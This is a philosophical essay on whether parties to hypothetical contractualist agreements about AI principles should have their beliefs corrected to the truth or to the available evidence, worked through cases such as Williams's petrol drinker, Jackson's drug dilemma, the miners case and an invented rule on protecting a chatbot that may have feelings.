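# Correcting beliefs to the truth or to the best available evidence in hypothetical agreements about AI principles

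## What does it mean to correct beliefs in a hypothetical agreement?

A hypothetical agreement is one that people would reach under stated conditions, though nobody has actually made it. Philosophers use such agreements to test moral and political principles. Roughly, a principle passes if the people who must live under it would accept it, or could not reasonably refuse it, once certain defects in their actual situation were removed. Theories of this kind are called contractualism, which *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes as judging actions by principles that free and equal individuals could agree on. Some researchers now propose the same test for the principles that govern AI systems.

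Developers already publish principles for their models. Anthropic introduced *Claude's Constitution* in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), and OpenAI explains its Model Spec in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Both companies train their models toward these texts, so a sentence in one of them can affect a very large number of people.

The people an AI system affects want different things, and someone has to choose between them. OpenAI concedes that its models often face questions with no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on. If a developer writes in its own answer, one party has imposed its view on all the others. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, call this the problem of domination and recommend agreement as the way to avoid it. The usual alternatives are to have an AI system follow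 human intentions, or to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argued that both give too little guidance to a system that deals with many parties, and that both rest on the wrong kind of justification. Gabriel would align AI systems with the principles that fair processes produce. Actual negotiation among everyone a system affects is slow and expensive where it is possible at all, so the agreement usually has to be simulated.

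The best-known formula for such an agreement comes from T. M. Scanlon's essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982). Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would violate any system of rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". For example, lying and stealing are wrong because people can reasonably reject principles that permit them (Cohen 2015, *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*). Objections count one person at a time, so many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one person's larger complaint (*Contractualism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

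In Scanlon's formula, "unforced" excludes coercion and also bad terms that a person accepts because others can hold out longer. "Reasonably" excludes the objection of someone who refuses a burden when every alternative would put a much greater burden on somebody else. (Scanlon preferred "reject" to "accept" because an unusually self-sacrificing person might accept a severe hardship that she was entitled to refuse.) He meant "informed" to exclude agreement based on superstition or false belief about the consequences of actions, even where the false belief was reasonable. A person who researched the facts carefully and still got them wrong therefore cannot base an objection on her mistake.

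In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still thinks it is important to justify conduct to others, but he regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on some actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. If agreement itself made a principle valid, one might insist on consulting people as they are, mistakes included. On Scanlon's view, one has to ask what reasons people really have, and they can be wrong about that.

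### The man who wants gin

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is actually petrol. If the man mixed it with tonic and drank it, his belief would explain why, and he would be acting rationally relative to that belief. Williams still found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink it, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. On Williams's rule, a desire gives someone no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong in thinking that the action would serve it.

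Now suppose the bar proposes a rule that lets staff take bottles away from customers, and the man objects because he would lose his drink. Once he learns that the bottle doesn't contain gin, his objection fails by his own standards, because he wanted gin and the rule takes none from him. Nobody had to persuade him to drink less or to care more about the other customers.

Philosophers use the term idealization for any improvement to people's information or reasoning made before asking what they would accept. A *party* to the hypothetical agreement is a person as the procedure represents her, with her beliefs altered as the idealization requires. The bar case shows *minimal idealization*, which removes only factual errors and inconsistencies and leaves values as they are. *Human Welfare*, a review in the London Review of Books, describes both preferences corrected for faulty information and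 a stronger idealization, required by the economist John Harsanyi, that also removes sadism, envy, resentment and malice. A minimally idealized party may still envy her neighbor, but not for a car she mistakenly believes he owns.

Facts and values are harder to separate in some cases than in others. "This machine suffers" is a factual claim, however difficult to check, but minimal idealization does not change the value judgment that a machine's suffering matters as much as a dog's. Talk of a machine's "moral status" tends to mix the two kinds of claim.

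There is a good case for at least this much correction. Levine and colleagues count an agreement as valid only if it is free from deception, and an honest mistake can cost a person as much as a lie would have done. Their formal model makes the dependence on facts easy to see. One way to define the ideal agreement, they suggest, is as the arrangement $x$ that maximizes the product of everyone's gains,

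$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x),$$

where $\Delta u_i(x)$ is what person $i$ gains from $x$ compared with no cooperation. Every factor in that product depends on what the arrangement would actually do to someone. A party who is mistaken about its effects on her brings the wrong number to the table, and the arrangement that comes out on top may then be one that harms her.

### Corrected to what?

The petrol case is easier than real disputes because everyone who hears the story knows what is in the bottle. In a real dispute, somebody has to specify the standard for judging the parties' beliefs mistaken. There are at least five candidates, listed here from the strongest correction to the weakest.

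1. Every fact, including facts about the future. This is the *truth standard* in its fullest form: the parties know things that nobody knows and perhaps nobody ever will, and they know how each choice turns out.
2. Whatever inquiry could discover. The parties have the results of investigations that nobody has yet carried out, but any fact that no investigation could reach stays hidden from them.
3. What the present evidence supports. Under this *evidence standard* the parties believe each claim as strongly as the evidence available at a stated time warrants.
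4. What the relevant experts agree on. Under this *consensus standard* the parties accept what the experts jointly accept, and where the experts have no common view, they get no correction.
5. What this particular person could find out with reasonable effort.

The order is only approximate. Experts sometimes agree on more than their evidence supports, and the weakest standard occasionally corrects a belief that the consensus standard would leave untouched. For example, a customer in a bar can sniff a bottle and learn something that no experts have an opinion on. Further down the list, the parties generally differ less from the people they represent.

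That distance is the main reason to want a weak standard. Tyndal's *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities* explains this worry using the work of the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the idealized version of a person knows far more than she could be expected to learn, a rule that satisfies the idealized version has not been justified to *her*. Gaus therefore credits people only with the reasons they would reach through a "respectable amount" of good reasoning. In his example, a man has no reason to cross a bridge that looks unsafe. He would have a reason if he were an engineer who had just finished a study showing that the bridge was much safer than it looked.

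Tyndal objects, fairly, that the engineer has more information than the other man but has not reasoned any harder. Gaus does not specify how much information a person must go and get. It seems fair to expect someone to spend twenty minutes on a medical website or to open the letter on the kitchen table. It seems less fair to expect him to attend a lecture on estate planning, and not fair at all to expect him to master electromagnetic theory, yet all of this information is in some sense available. Williams had faced a similar problem. He allowed that a fact someone doesn't know can give him a reason, but only if its relevance to what he is doing is "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise one should say that he *would* have a reason if he knew.

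At the other end, Levine and colleagues describe the ideal case as a negotiation among rational actors with perfect information, which on the plainest reading puts them at or near the top of the list. But they also define a contract as something that leaves each person better off "in expectation", and a party who knew how everything would turn out would not need expectations. Their paper is about how an AI system can approximate an ideal agreement efficiently, so they don't need to settle whether the parties know every outcome, but someone who wanted to derive an actual rule from the ideal would.

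For many errors, the choice of standard makes no difference. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason Liberalism and the Certification of Scientific Claims*, gives the belief that the world is flat as an example of a clear falsehood that should not let a citizen block the justification of a law. Suppose someone who believes the earth is flat therefore rejects a rule that AI systems plan long flights as routes over a globe. His objection fails on all five standards: the earth is round, inquiry discovered this long ago, the present evidence for it is overwhelming, the experts agree, and he could confirm it himself in an afternoon.

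The standards diverge when one of these conditions fails. A fact may be unknown, or even unknowable. Scientists may have evidence but disagree about what it shows. Or the question may be about the future, which no one can observe yet.

### A chatbot that may or may not have feelings

One example combines most of these conditions. Suppose people must agree on a rule about how far to protect a widely used chatbot from harsh treatment. A strict rule would restrict what users may do with the chatbot and cost its operator money, while a lax rule would let users treat it as they like. There is a true answer to whether the chatbot has feelings, but nobody knows it, and the experts disagree.

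A modest rule of this kind already exists. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that from November 12, 2026, Anthropic's usage policy will prohibit sustained, needless cruelty toward its models in extreme cases. The policy will still allow ordinary frustration, criticism, dark fiction and research. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* traces the rule back to August 2025, when Anthropic let two of its models end conversations with abusive users. The company said then that it did not know whether its AI could have moral status and preferred to take easy precautions in case it did. According to the constitution, as quoted in Fortune (2026), Anthropic wants neither to "overstate the likelihood" that Claude matters morally nor to dismiss the idea out of hand.

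In this example, the unknown fact also affects who can object. Scanlon held that morality covers any being to which it makes sense to justify something, which first requires that things can go better or worse for that being. A trustee can then accept or refuse principles on its behalf. If the chatbot has feelings, a trustee may have a serious complaint against the lax rule. If it has none, and nothing else can go well or badly for it, the trustee has nobody to represent, and the inconvenience to users may be enough to reject the strict rule.

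Under the truth standard, the parties know whether the chatbot is conscious, so they may well agree quickly, although no living person could say what they had agreed on. If they know only what inquiry could discover, the result depends on whether inquiry can detect consciousness. Anthropic leaves that open too. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes its remark that some questions about AI sentience "may never be fully resolved". With only the present evidence, the parties are unsure and have to agree on a rule anyway. The consensus standard hardly helps them because there is no consensus on the point, so a user who is certain that the chatbot is a mere machine and another who is certain that it suffers both stay certain. With reasonable effort, either of them would at least learn that the experts disagree, which ought to make them a little less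 certain.

Describing how unsure the parties are requires two notions of probability. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that reflects what someone knows. A *chance* is a probability that belongs to the world and would remain even if someone knew every present fact. A party who thinks there is a one in ten probability that the chatbot has feelings is stating a credence, because the chatbot already has feelings or lacks them, and knowing every present fact would move her to 0 or 1. On the usual reading of the physics, the probability that a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour is a chance. A party who knew every present fact would still be unsure whether the atom will decay, and she could be certain only if she also knew the future.

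## Why correct beliefs to the truth, and why only to the evidence?

Philosophers disagreed about how much an imaginary judge should know long before anyone tried to derive rules for AI systems from an imaginary agreement. Some defined right action by the reactions of an ideal observer. Others defined a person's good as whatever she would want if she were better informed. They all had to specify what the ideal person knows, and some gave her the whole truth while others gave her only the evidence available in her time. Most of these theories are about one observer or one person's life rather than an agreement among many people. They still matter here because a party usually objects to a principle as bad for her, and she can be wrong about that.

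### The case for the truth

Roderick Firth gave his judge the most knowledge. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he imagined an observer who knows every non-ethical fact and can vividly picture how things are for everyone involved. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out ethical facts because he wanted to define "right" by the observer's reactions, and the definition would be circular if the observer already had to know what was right. Kawall explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) that in theories of this kind, an action is right because the observer would approve of it, and he does not detect a rightness it already had.

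If Firth's observer considered the rule about the chatbot, he would know whether the chatbot has feelings, since that is a non-ethical fact, but he would not have been told how much such feelings matter.

Peter Railton applied a similar idea to the good of a single person. On his account, which Murphy (1999) quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his situation from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no mistakes in reasoning. Railton needs the phrase "want himself to want" because the informed self may not want for himself what he wants for his actual self. Someone who knows how a detective novel ends may have no wish to read it but still want his ignorant self to read it. The informed self advises the actual person with that person's situation in mind.

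*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives a simple example of why such an adviser might be useful. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but the two are incompatible in ways she does not know about, and the marriage would be unhappy. Marrying him would be bad for her even if she had no way to discover the incompatibility before the wedding.

Scanlon asked for less than Firth or Railton did. He ruled out false beliefs, even reasonable ones, but he did not say that the parties should also learn truths nobody has discovered. Sobel points out that Williams, too, required only that a person have no false beliefs, not that she have full information.

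Removing an error and supplying a truth can lead to different agreements. Suppose the chatbot does have feelings, and a user is sure that it has none. His belief is false however good his grounds are, so on Scanlon's wording he cannot base an objection on it. Without that belief, he may have no opinion at all, and he could still object that the strict rule burdens him for no known benefit. He could not say that if he knew that the chatbot suffered. But even removing an error requires knowing the truth. If one user is certain that the chatbot suffers and another is certain that it does not, whoever corrects them has to know which of the two is wrong. Scanlon's text therefore supports the truth standard where the parties are in error, but does not settle which standard applies where they are merely ignorant.

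A medical case that Tyndal takes from the philosopher Holly Smith helps explain why a reasonable error should count against an agreement. In 1954, a doctor treated a premature baby's breathing trouble with a high concentration of oxygen, which severely damaged her eyes. He had not read the latest issue of his medical journal, which described a study showing that high oxygen causes blindness and that lower concentrations work equally well. Smith asked whether his ignorance excuses him.

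Suppose instead that the case happened before anyone had done the study. The doctor had read everything available, so nobody could blame him. Doctors, hospitals and parents had all agreed, on the best evidence of the time, that premature babies with breathing trouble should get high oxygen. The children still went blind. Their parents had accepted the principle because they wanted healthy children, and a gentler treatment would have served that purpose just as well. This is the strongest argument for the truth standard. The doctor's excuse protects him from blame, but it gives the children no reason to accept the principle. It would also be odd to call the result bad luck, because high oxygen was already dangerous when the parents agreed to it, and it was dangerous for every baby who received it.

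### The case for the evidence

Richard Brandt defended an ideal observer theory early in his career, but in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he instead proposed to define "good" as what it is rational to desire, meaning what a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant information and sees which of her desires survive. Nobody may sway her with prestige, rewards, punishments or value-laden language. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, quotes Brandt's account of the information she may use. It consists of what "the science of [his] day" accepts, factual claims that publicly accessible evidence justifies, and the principles of logic.

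A user who went through Brandt's procedure today would picture everything researchers have found out about how the chatbot works and still not know whether it has feelings.

Brandt's limit has an awkward consequence in the oxygen case. A parent who went through cognitive psychotherapy would have wanted high oxygen for her baby before the study, but not after it. On Brandt's definition, then, high oxygen was good until the results came out. Most people would say instead that it had been bad all along and the researchers discovered this. A defender of Brandt who wants to agree has to let in a fact that the science of the day did not contain. If he lets it in because it matters to the baby, he has no obvious ground for keeping out other facts that matter to the baby, and he ends up close to Railton's view.

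Brandt could also refuse. Sobel places him among philosophers who wanted to replace a confused ordinary notion of value with a better one, and someone who is reforming a word can accept that it will apply differently afterward. But then Brandt cannot say the parents were wrong about what was good for their children, only that they would have wanted something else a year later.

Gaus limited the correction to what the person could work out, whereas Brandt had limited it to what was publicly known. Under Gaus's moderate idealization, a reason that someone could reach by a respectable amount of reasoning is sufficient only if the same reasoning would not also reveal a roughly equally accessible reason against it. Tyndal expresses the underlying idea by distinguishing the reasons there *are* for a person to do something from the reasons she *has*.

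He illustrates it with a woman named Susan, who cannot decide between two houses, so she flips a coin and buys house A. In one version, the house has a mold problem that any licensed inspector would have found, but Susan did not hire one. Buyers in the United States generally know to hire an inspector, so Tyndal thinks she had a reason not to buy the house. In another version, Susan did hire an inspector, but chemicals from an old spill at a nearby laundry have corroded the water line. She could have learned of this only by ordering a special environmental report and questioning the neighbors. There was again a reason not to buy the house, but Susan did not have it. If the inspector had told her to order the report, she would have been responsible for what was in it.

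Tyndal works such cases up into a rough criterion, which he offers as a sketch. A person is responsible for a piece of information only if she knows that she faces a decision that calls for it. In addition, at least one of the following must hold:

- her society or profession expects people like her to know it;
- a reliable source has told her how to find it out;
- she has made a commitment that requires her to know it, as a husband does who agrees to manage the family's bills;
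- the stakes are exceptionally high and she has time to investigate thoroughly.

The doctor in 1954 was responsible for knowing the study's results if the medical profession expected him to read that journal, but a doctor working before the study was not.

Tyndal cares about this because people make demands on each other. He calls a demand authoritarian if the person facing it "does not and cannot rationally endorse" the principle behind it. Someone who insists that Susan was wrong to buy the house with the bad water line is holding her to a fact she had no duty to discover.

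The argument is stronger when nobody knows the fact. Suppose the strict rule about the chatbot is correct because the chatbot suffers, though no one has established that it does. A user asks the operator why he may not insult it for fun. The operator cannot truthfully say that she knows it suffers. If she says so anyway, she is guessing, and she might have guessed just as confidently if the chatbot had felt nothing. Basing rules on an agreement was meant to keep one party from imposing its opinion on the others, and a justification that nobody is in a position to give cannot do that, even if it is sound.

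This seems to me a better argument for public evidence than for Gaus's personal version. Tyndal's criterion makes an engineer responsible for facts about a bridge that a passing hiker can ignore. That is sensible for deciding whether to criticize the hiker, but the two may also have to agree on a rule about who may use the bridge. If each considers only the facts he was responsible for knowing, they will reason from different facts about the same bridge. The natural remedy is to give both of them all the evidence that either could produce, which is close to Brandt's standard. (John Rawls allowed scientific findings only when they are not controversial.) Gaus thought that expert advice and the growth of social knowledge already give ordinary people access to fairly sophisticated conclusions, so he might not have objected much to this remedy.

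Gaus would have objected to giving the parties full information. According to Tyndal, he denied that fully rational people would necessarily converge, so on his view two parties who both knew everything might still disagree.

### Why idealize at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raised a more basic problem for theories on which something is good or right because people would respond to it in a certain way under improved conditions. He asked what justifies consulting the desires people would have under those conditions rather than their actual desires.

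Enoch's main example, which Sobel quotes, is a watch. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch before using it to tell the time, because the time does not depend on the watch. But if the reading on the watch *made* it that time, any reading would be correct, and a fresh battery would not make it more accurate. Enoch thought that theories that ground a person's good in her desires had the same problem. If her desires make things good for her, it is hard to see what is wrong with the desires she has now. If informed desires are better because they are more likely to pick out what is good, something other than her desires must make it good.

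Enoch was willing to grant that corrected desires give more plausible results. He did not think this was enough, because one can invent many theories that do so, and starting from actual desires and then patching the failures looked ad hoc to him. He made an exception for philosophers who openly aim to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

Sobel answers that a desire based on a mistake is, in a sense, not for the thing the person gets. He compares correcting desires to carefully testing which ice cream people like best. The testers have tasters cleanse their palates between flavors, make sure they are about equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the same flavor for everyone. These steps make sure that the tasters respond to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste, without requiring the testers to decide in advance which flavor ought to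 win.

I find this convincing as far as it goes, and it supports the truth standard. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage that does not exist. She would still want it if all her evidence supported her beliefs about it, so Brandt's procedure would not help her. If desires should be for things as they really are, the best available evidence is good enough only when it is right.

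Anyone who favors the evidence standard therefore needs a different reason for correcting beliefs. The operator and the user suggest one, which is that people who impose a rule on others owe them a justification that somebody can actually give. This claim is about how people should treat each other, so it could be true even if Railton and Sobel are right about what is good for a person.

Contractualists who think that agreement makes a principle valid also have to answer Enoch. Scanlon has an easy reply because he now rests morality on people's reasons instead of on agreement. He can say that correcting the parties' beliefs makes their agreement a more reliable guide to what is right. The drawback is that the agreement then only helps us find out what is right and no longer makes it right.

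### How much truth can a party use?

It may be impossible for anyone to be "fully and vividly informed." Sobel requires the informed person to know what each option would be like to live through, and he admits that he, Velleman, Rosati and Loeb had all doubted whether that is possible. His own example was that a person who has sampled many possible kisses cannot then experience another one as her first.

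Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, attacks theories built on the common thought that we could judge our options well if we had enough information about them all at once. In his review, Norlin (1995) reports one of her premises, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information could threaten that connection. An adviser who had vividly lived through ten thousand possible versions of your life would know far more than you do about being a surgeon or a parent. But she might also have stopped caring about most of what you care about, and then it is not obvious why her wishes should settle anything for you.

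Loeb (1995) thought that full-information theories survive so many clever counterexamples because they appear to satisfy two powerful intuitions. These are, roughly, that what is good for someone should be able to motivate her, and that she can judge it better the more she knows. Loeb argued that no single theory can adequately accommodate both. The ten-thousand-lives adviser shows why one might agree, since each further life improves her knowledge but may also make her advice less able to motivate the person she advises.

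Brandt's standard has the same problem. A user who has never read a scientific paper may be as unmoved by current science as by facts that nobody knows. Brandt's standard includes less knowledge than Railton's, but it still doesn't ensure that the result will mean anything to the actual person.

Minimal idealization avoids the worst of this because it leaves values unchanged. Sobel discusses a related distinction. Williams's drinker learns that the bottle contains petrol and so won't give him the drink he wanted, whereas someone who tastes pineapple for the first time and loves it acquires a new desire. Parties to a hypothetical agreement can have the first sort of information without the second. For example, a party can learn that the chatbot suffers without feeling what its suffering is like. This limits the idealization, and Firth and Railton would probably have thought that such a party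 was still badly informed. But the puzzle about first kisses need not defeat the truth standard, which requires only true beliefs about what the principle would do.

### Truth as the criterion, evidence as the means

Many philosophers would say that the two sides are answering different questions. On this view, the truth determines which principle is correct, and people use evidence to find out which one that is. Similarly, a navigator who estimates his ship's position from the stars can calculate perfectly well and still be wrong, because the ship's position doesn't depend on his estimate.

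Kawall defends ideal observer theories along these lines. He quotes the philosopher Cynthia Stark, who pointed out that Firth never told people to emulate the ideal observer when they reason about particular situations. Firth was explaining what makes moral principles true. Scanlon likewise presented his formula as an account of what wrongness is, and he thought people could keep using ordinary moral arguments without a technical definition of the agreement.

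Kawall's opponents think the criterion is too remote to be useful. In a discussion of Hume, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord set out their worry that human beings cannot take up the standpoint of someone who knows everything, and cannot even guess his reactions, which would depend on subtle and distant effects that nobody can trace. Kawall replies that one can predict how a bat will behave without being able to echolocate. People need to be reliable about the ideal observer's reactions, not certain of them. He accepts that the observer's view of a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but nobody has given a reason to expect that it does. Some critics recommend talking to other people as a better way to uncover one's own biases. Kawall agrees, since such conversations are a good way to find out what the observer would approve of.

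This answers the complaint that nobody can meet the truth standard. It also describes the oxygen case naturally. The doctors made a reasonable estimate, the estimate was wrong, and the study gave them a reason to change the rule. If the evidence of the day defined the right rule, the old rule would have been correct until the study appeared. Someone who accepts that definition can still say that the doctors had good reason to run the study, because their evidence suggested that research is often useful. But she cannot say that they ran it to find out whether their rule was right.

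The distinction also helps with simulated agreements. Someone who builds one for an AI system can give the simulated parties only the information that people and machines have so far, so in practice she will always use some version of the evidence standard. If truth is the criterion, she should treat the result as an estimate that later findings can overturn.

Kawall says that people can get the information they need in a broad range of cases, but he concedes that in some complex situations they will lack crucial knowledge and judge badly. The chatbot case looks like one of these. If inquiry never settles whether the chatbot has feelings, nobody can check whether people's estimates of that are reliable.

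Kawall also leaves a problem about disagreement unsolved. Sayre-McCord observed that people who try to work out the ideal observer's view will differ exactly as they differ about the facts, so they will have no common standard by which to coordinate. Two users may both want the rule that fully informed parties would accept, while one is confident that the chatbot suffers and the other is confident that it does not. Kawall can explain how one of them might know the answer, but they still need a rule to live under, and the criterion does not give them one.

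Tyndal's worry also still applies, because he was asking what people may demand of one another. A principle can be correct even if the person enforcing it cannot justify it. One could consistently hold that the truth determines which principles are correct, and that people may enforce only principles with adequate public evidence. I think this is the most plausible way to combine the two standards, although it means people may sometimes have to do without a correct principle because nobody can yet defend it.

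Finally, it is not clear how people should use an estimate of what informed parties would choose. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the chatbot has feelings should probably conclude that informed parties would pick the lax rule. But she would be foolish to adopt that rule for this reason alone, since a precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely harm.

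## Can fully informed parties choose rules for people who are uncertain?

People who know how things will turn out do not need precautions. This is a problem for the truth standard, as an example from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) illustrates. Jill, a doctor, can choose among three drugs for her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which, even after studying the literature carefully.

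Jill should give drug A. If she picks B or C, she takes a 50 percent risk of killing John, and at best she fully cures a condition he can live with. But a doctor who knew all the facts would never give drug A, because she would know whether B or C was the cure and would give him that one.

Suppose a hospital tries to derive a rule for doctors in Jill's position from an agreement among fully informed patients and doctors. The parties know which drug cures, so they agree on that drug. The hospital cannot know which drug that is, because no actual person does. It can work out only that the parties did not choose drug A, which is the drug Jill should give.

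Unlike the doctors in the oxygen case, Jill has no false beliefs. A procedure that only removed errors would leave her as unsure as before, so she would still choose drug A, the safe one. She would stop choosing it if the procedure also gave her information she lacked.

Donald Regan had published a case with the same structure in 1980, and Derek Parfit later used a version about miners. In Kolodny and MacFarlane's telling in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody knows which, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Everyone lives if they block the miners' shaft, and everyone drowns if they block the other. If they block neither, only the lowest miner drowns. They should block neither, although they know that some other choice would be better.

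A simple argument seems to contradict this conclusion. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers should block A. If the miners are in shaft B, they should block B. The miners are in one or the other, so the rescuers should block one of the shafts. Each step looks plausible, but a rescuer who blocked either shaft might drown ten people. Kolodny and MacFarlane think the best solution is to deny that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P", is always valid for conditionals of this sort. Anyone who derives a rule from the choices of fully informed parties risks reasoning the same way. She works out what they would choose in each possible case, and concludes that people who don't know which case they are in should make one of those choices.

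### Three senses of "wrong"

Parfit thought that people sometimes disagree needlessly about such cases because they use "wrong" in different senses. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* gives his definitions, which are roughly these:

- An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts.
- An act is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.
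- An act is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong if our actual beliefs about those facts were true.

For example, a man takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. His act is wrong relative to his beliefs but right relative to the facts, because it saves the baby's life. In a second case, a kinder man reads on the wrapper that the candy is poisonous to infants, fails to conclude that it would harm this baby, and lets the baby keep it. He acts wrongly relative to both the facts and the evidence, but not relative to his beliefs.

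Parties judge rules in the fact-relative sense under the truth standard and in the evidence-relative sense under the evidence standard. If their beliefs were not corrected, they would judge rules in the belief-relative sense.

Parfit's definitions need a repair before they fit cases like Jill's. Kiesewetter (2012) points out in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* that the rescuers' beliefs are already true, since the miners are in one of the two shafts, as the rescuers believe. Supposing those beliefs true therefore changes nothing, and under the definition the rescuers should still do whatever is best given the facts, which is never the cautious option. Parfit wanted the opposite result, since he said that people deciding what to do can ignore the fact-relative sense. An obvious repair is to judge an act by the prospects it offers on the evidence, without assuming anything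 the evidence leaves unsettled.

Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, describes the usual way to evaluate an action whose outcome is uncertain, which is to calculate its *expected value*. This is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Burri takes the probability to be the credence that a conscientious and statistically competent reasoner would have given the evidence.

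### The chatbot rule in numbers

The table applies this method to the chatbot, using invented numbers. People must choose among full protection (the strict rule), no protection (the lax rule), and limited precautions, such as letting the chatbot end abusive conversations. The precautions inconvenience users a little and would prevent most of the chatbot's suffering, if it can suffer. Higher numbers are worse.

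| Rule | Loss if the chatbot has feelings | Loss if it has none | Expected loss at credence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 0 | 60 | 48 |
| No protection | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Cheap precautions | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column assumes a credence of 0.2 that the chatbot has feelings. The expected loss for full protection is $0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 60 = 48$. Cheap precautions have by far the lowest expected loss, but parties who know the truth never choose them. They choose full protection if the chatbot has feelings and no protection if it doesn't.

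At a credence of 0.2, the informed parties would choose no protection with 80 percent probability. But if people go without protection for that reason, their expected loss is 20, twice the burden of the precautions.

Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a driver who makes the same mistake as she approaches a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best choice in light of all the facts, but she should still slow down. They quote Allan Gibbard's explanation that knowing what is best given the facts only ranks the options, while a decision under uncertainty also depends on how much better or worse each option is. If the hazard were a mud puddle rather than a collision, the driver might reasonably take the chance, even though the ranking and the probabilities would be the same.

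The same thing happens if precautions for the chatbot cost 30 instead of 10. Going without protection then has the lowest expected loss, so people should drop the precautions. The informed parties would still make the same choices, so no one can tell from those choices when precautions have become too expensive.

This complicates the idea that truth is the criterion and evidence is the means of finding out what meets it. Truth may still determine how much loss each rule would cause. But someone who uses the evidence only to estimate which rule the informed parties would pick will choose badly. She needs to use it to estimate the losses from each rule, and the rule she then chooses may be one she knows the informed parties would reject.

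The table adds everyone's losses together, so it does not show who bears them, which matters a great deal to contractualists. The figure of 0.2 is also somewhat doubtful. Burri argues that a conscientious reasoner usually cannot honestly put a number on the risk of one person's particular action. A man who wants to know how dangerous it is to walk his pit bull may find national averages, but they won't be about his dog. People don't even have averages for the feelings of chatbots. Still, cheap precautions have the lowest expected loss over a wide range of credences, so the example does not depend on 0.2 being exactly right.

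### The better-informed adviser

Objectivists, such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not she knows them. They can agree that Jill would deserve blame for giving B or C, but they deny that she therefore ought to give A.

Kiesewetter replies in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011) that this leaves Jill without guidance. She already knows that drug A is not what she ought to give in the objectivist's sense. If she acted on that knowledge, she would have to rule out A and risk John's life. The hospital has the same problem, because it needs a rule that doctors can act on, and a standard for grading the results afterward doesn't give them one.

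The objectivists' better argument is about advice. Suppose a colleague knows that C is the cure. She will tell Jill to give C, and it would be perverse of her to recommend A just because Jill's evidence supports it. Jill would probably admit that she had been wrong to settle on A. Thomson said that when people ask for her moral advice, she sees her job as finding out "what *is* the case" and not just studying what they believe. If people want the answer of whoever knows most, fully informed parties seem to be the ideal advisers.

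Kiesewetter's response depends on timing. On his view, what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she acts, which may be better than the evidence she has while she is still making up her mind. By the time she gives the drug, the colleague will have told her about C. The colleague therefore speaks truly when she says that Jill ought to give C. If the colleague is out of earshot, Jill ought to give A, even though the colleague knows that C would cure John. The same is true if Jill can hear her but has good reason not to trust her. (If Jill's distrust is unreasonable, the evidence is available to her and she ought to give C.)

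Kolodny and MacFarlane think this gets advisers wrong. An adviser who knows which shaft the miners are in can sensibly believe that the rescuers ought to block it, even if he expects them not to believe him, because his opinion is about the miners and not about the effect of his words. Kiesewetter answers that advisers normally assume they will pass on what they know. He thinks an adviser who cannot do so should, on reflection, agree that the rescuers ought to play safe. Kolodny and MacFarlane may be right about how people use "ought", but that would not make it sensible for rescuers who have heard nothing to pick a shaft.

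Fully informed parties to a hypothetical agreement would know whether the chatbot has feelings, but because they are imaginary, the people who imagine them cannot learn anything new from them. The argument from advice gives a reason to want such parties' advice if it were available, but it does not help anyone choose a rule without that advice.

Limiting the parties to what inquiry could discover does not help much either. Thomson later took a similar step, holding, roughly, that only facts available to some human being matter. Kiesewetter objects that a doctor who accepted this would still have to refuse drug A if she knew that someone she could not reach knew which drug was the cure. In the chatbot case, if inquiry could settle whether the chatbot has feelings, the parties know the answer and never choose precautions. Otherwise, they remain unsure and may well choose them. So people today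 would have to know whether the question is answerable before they could know whether precautions are the right rule.

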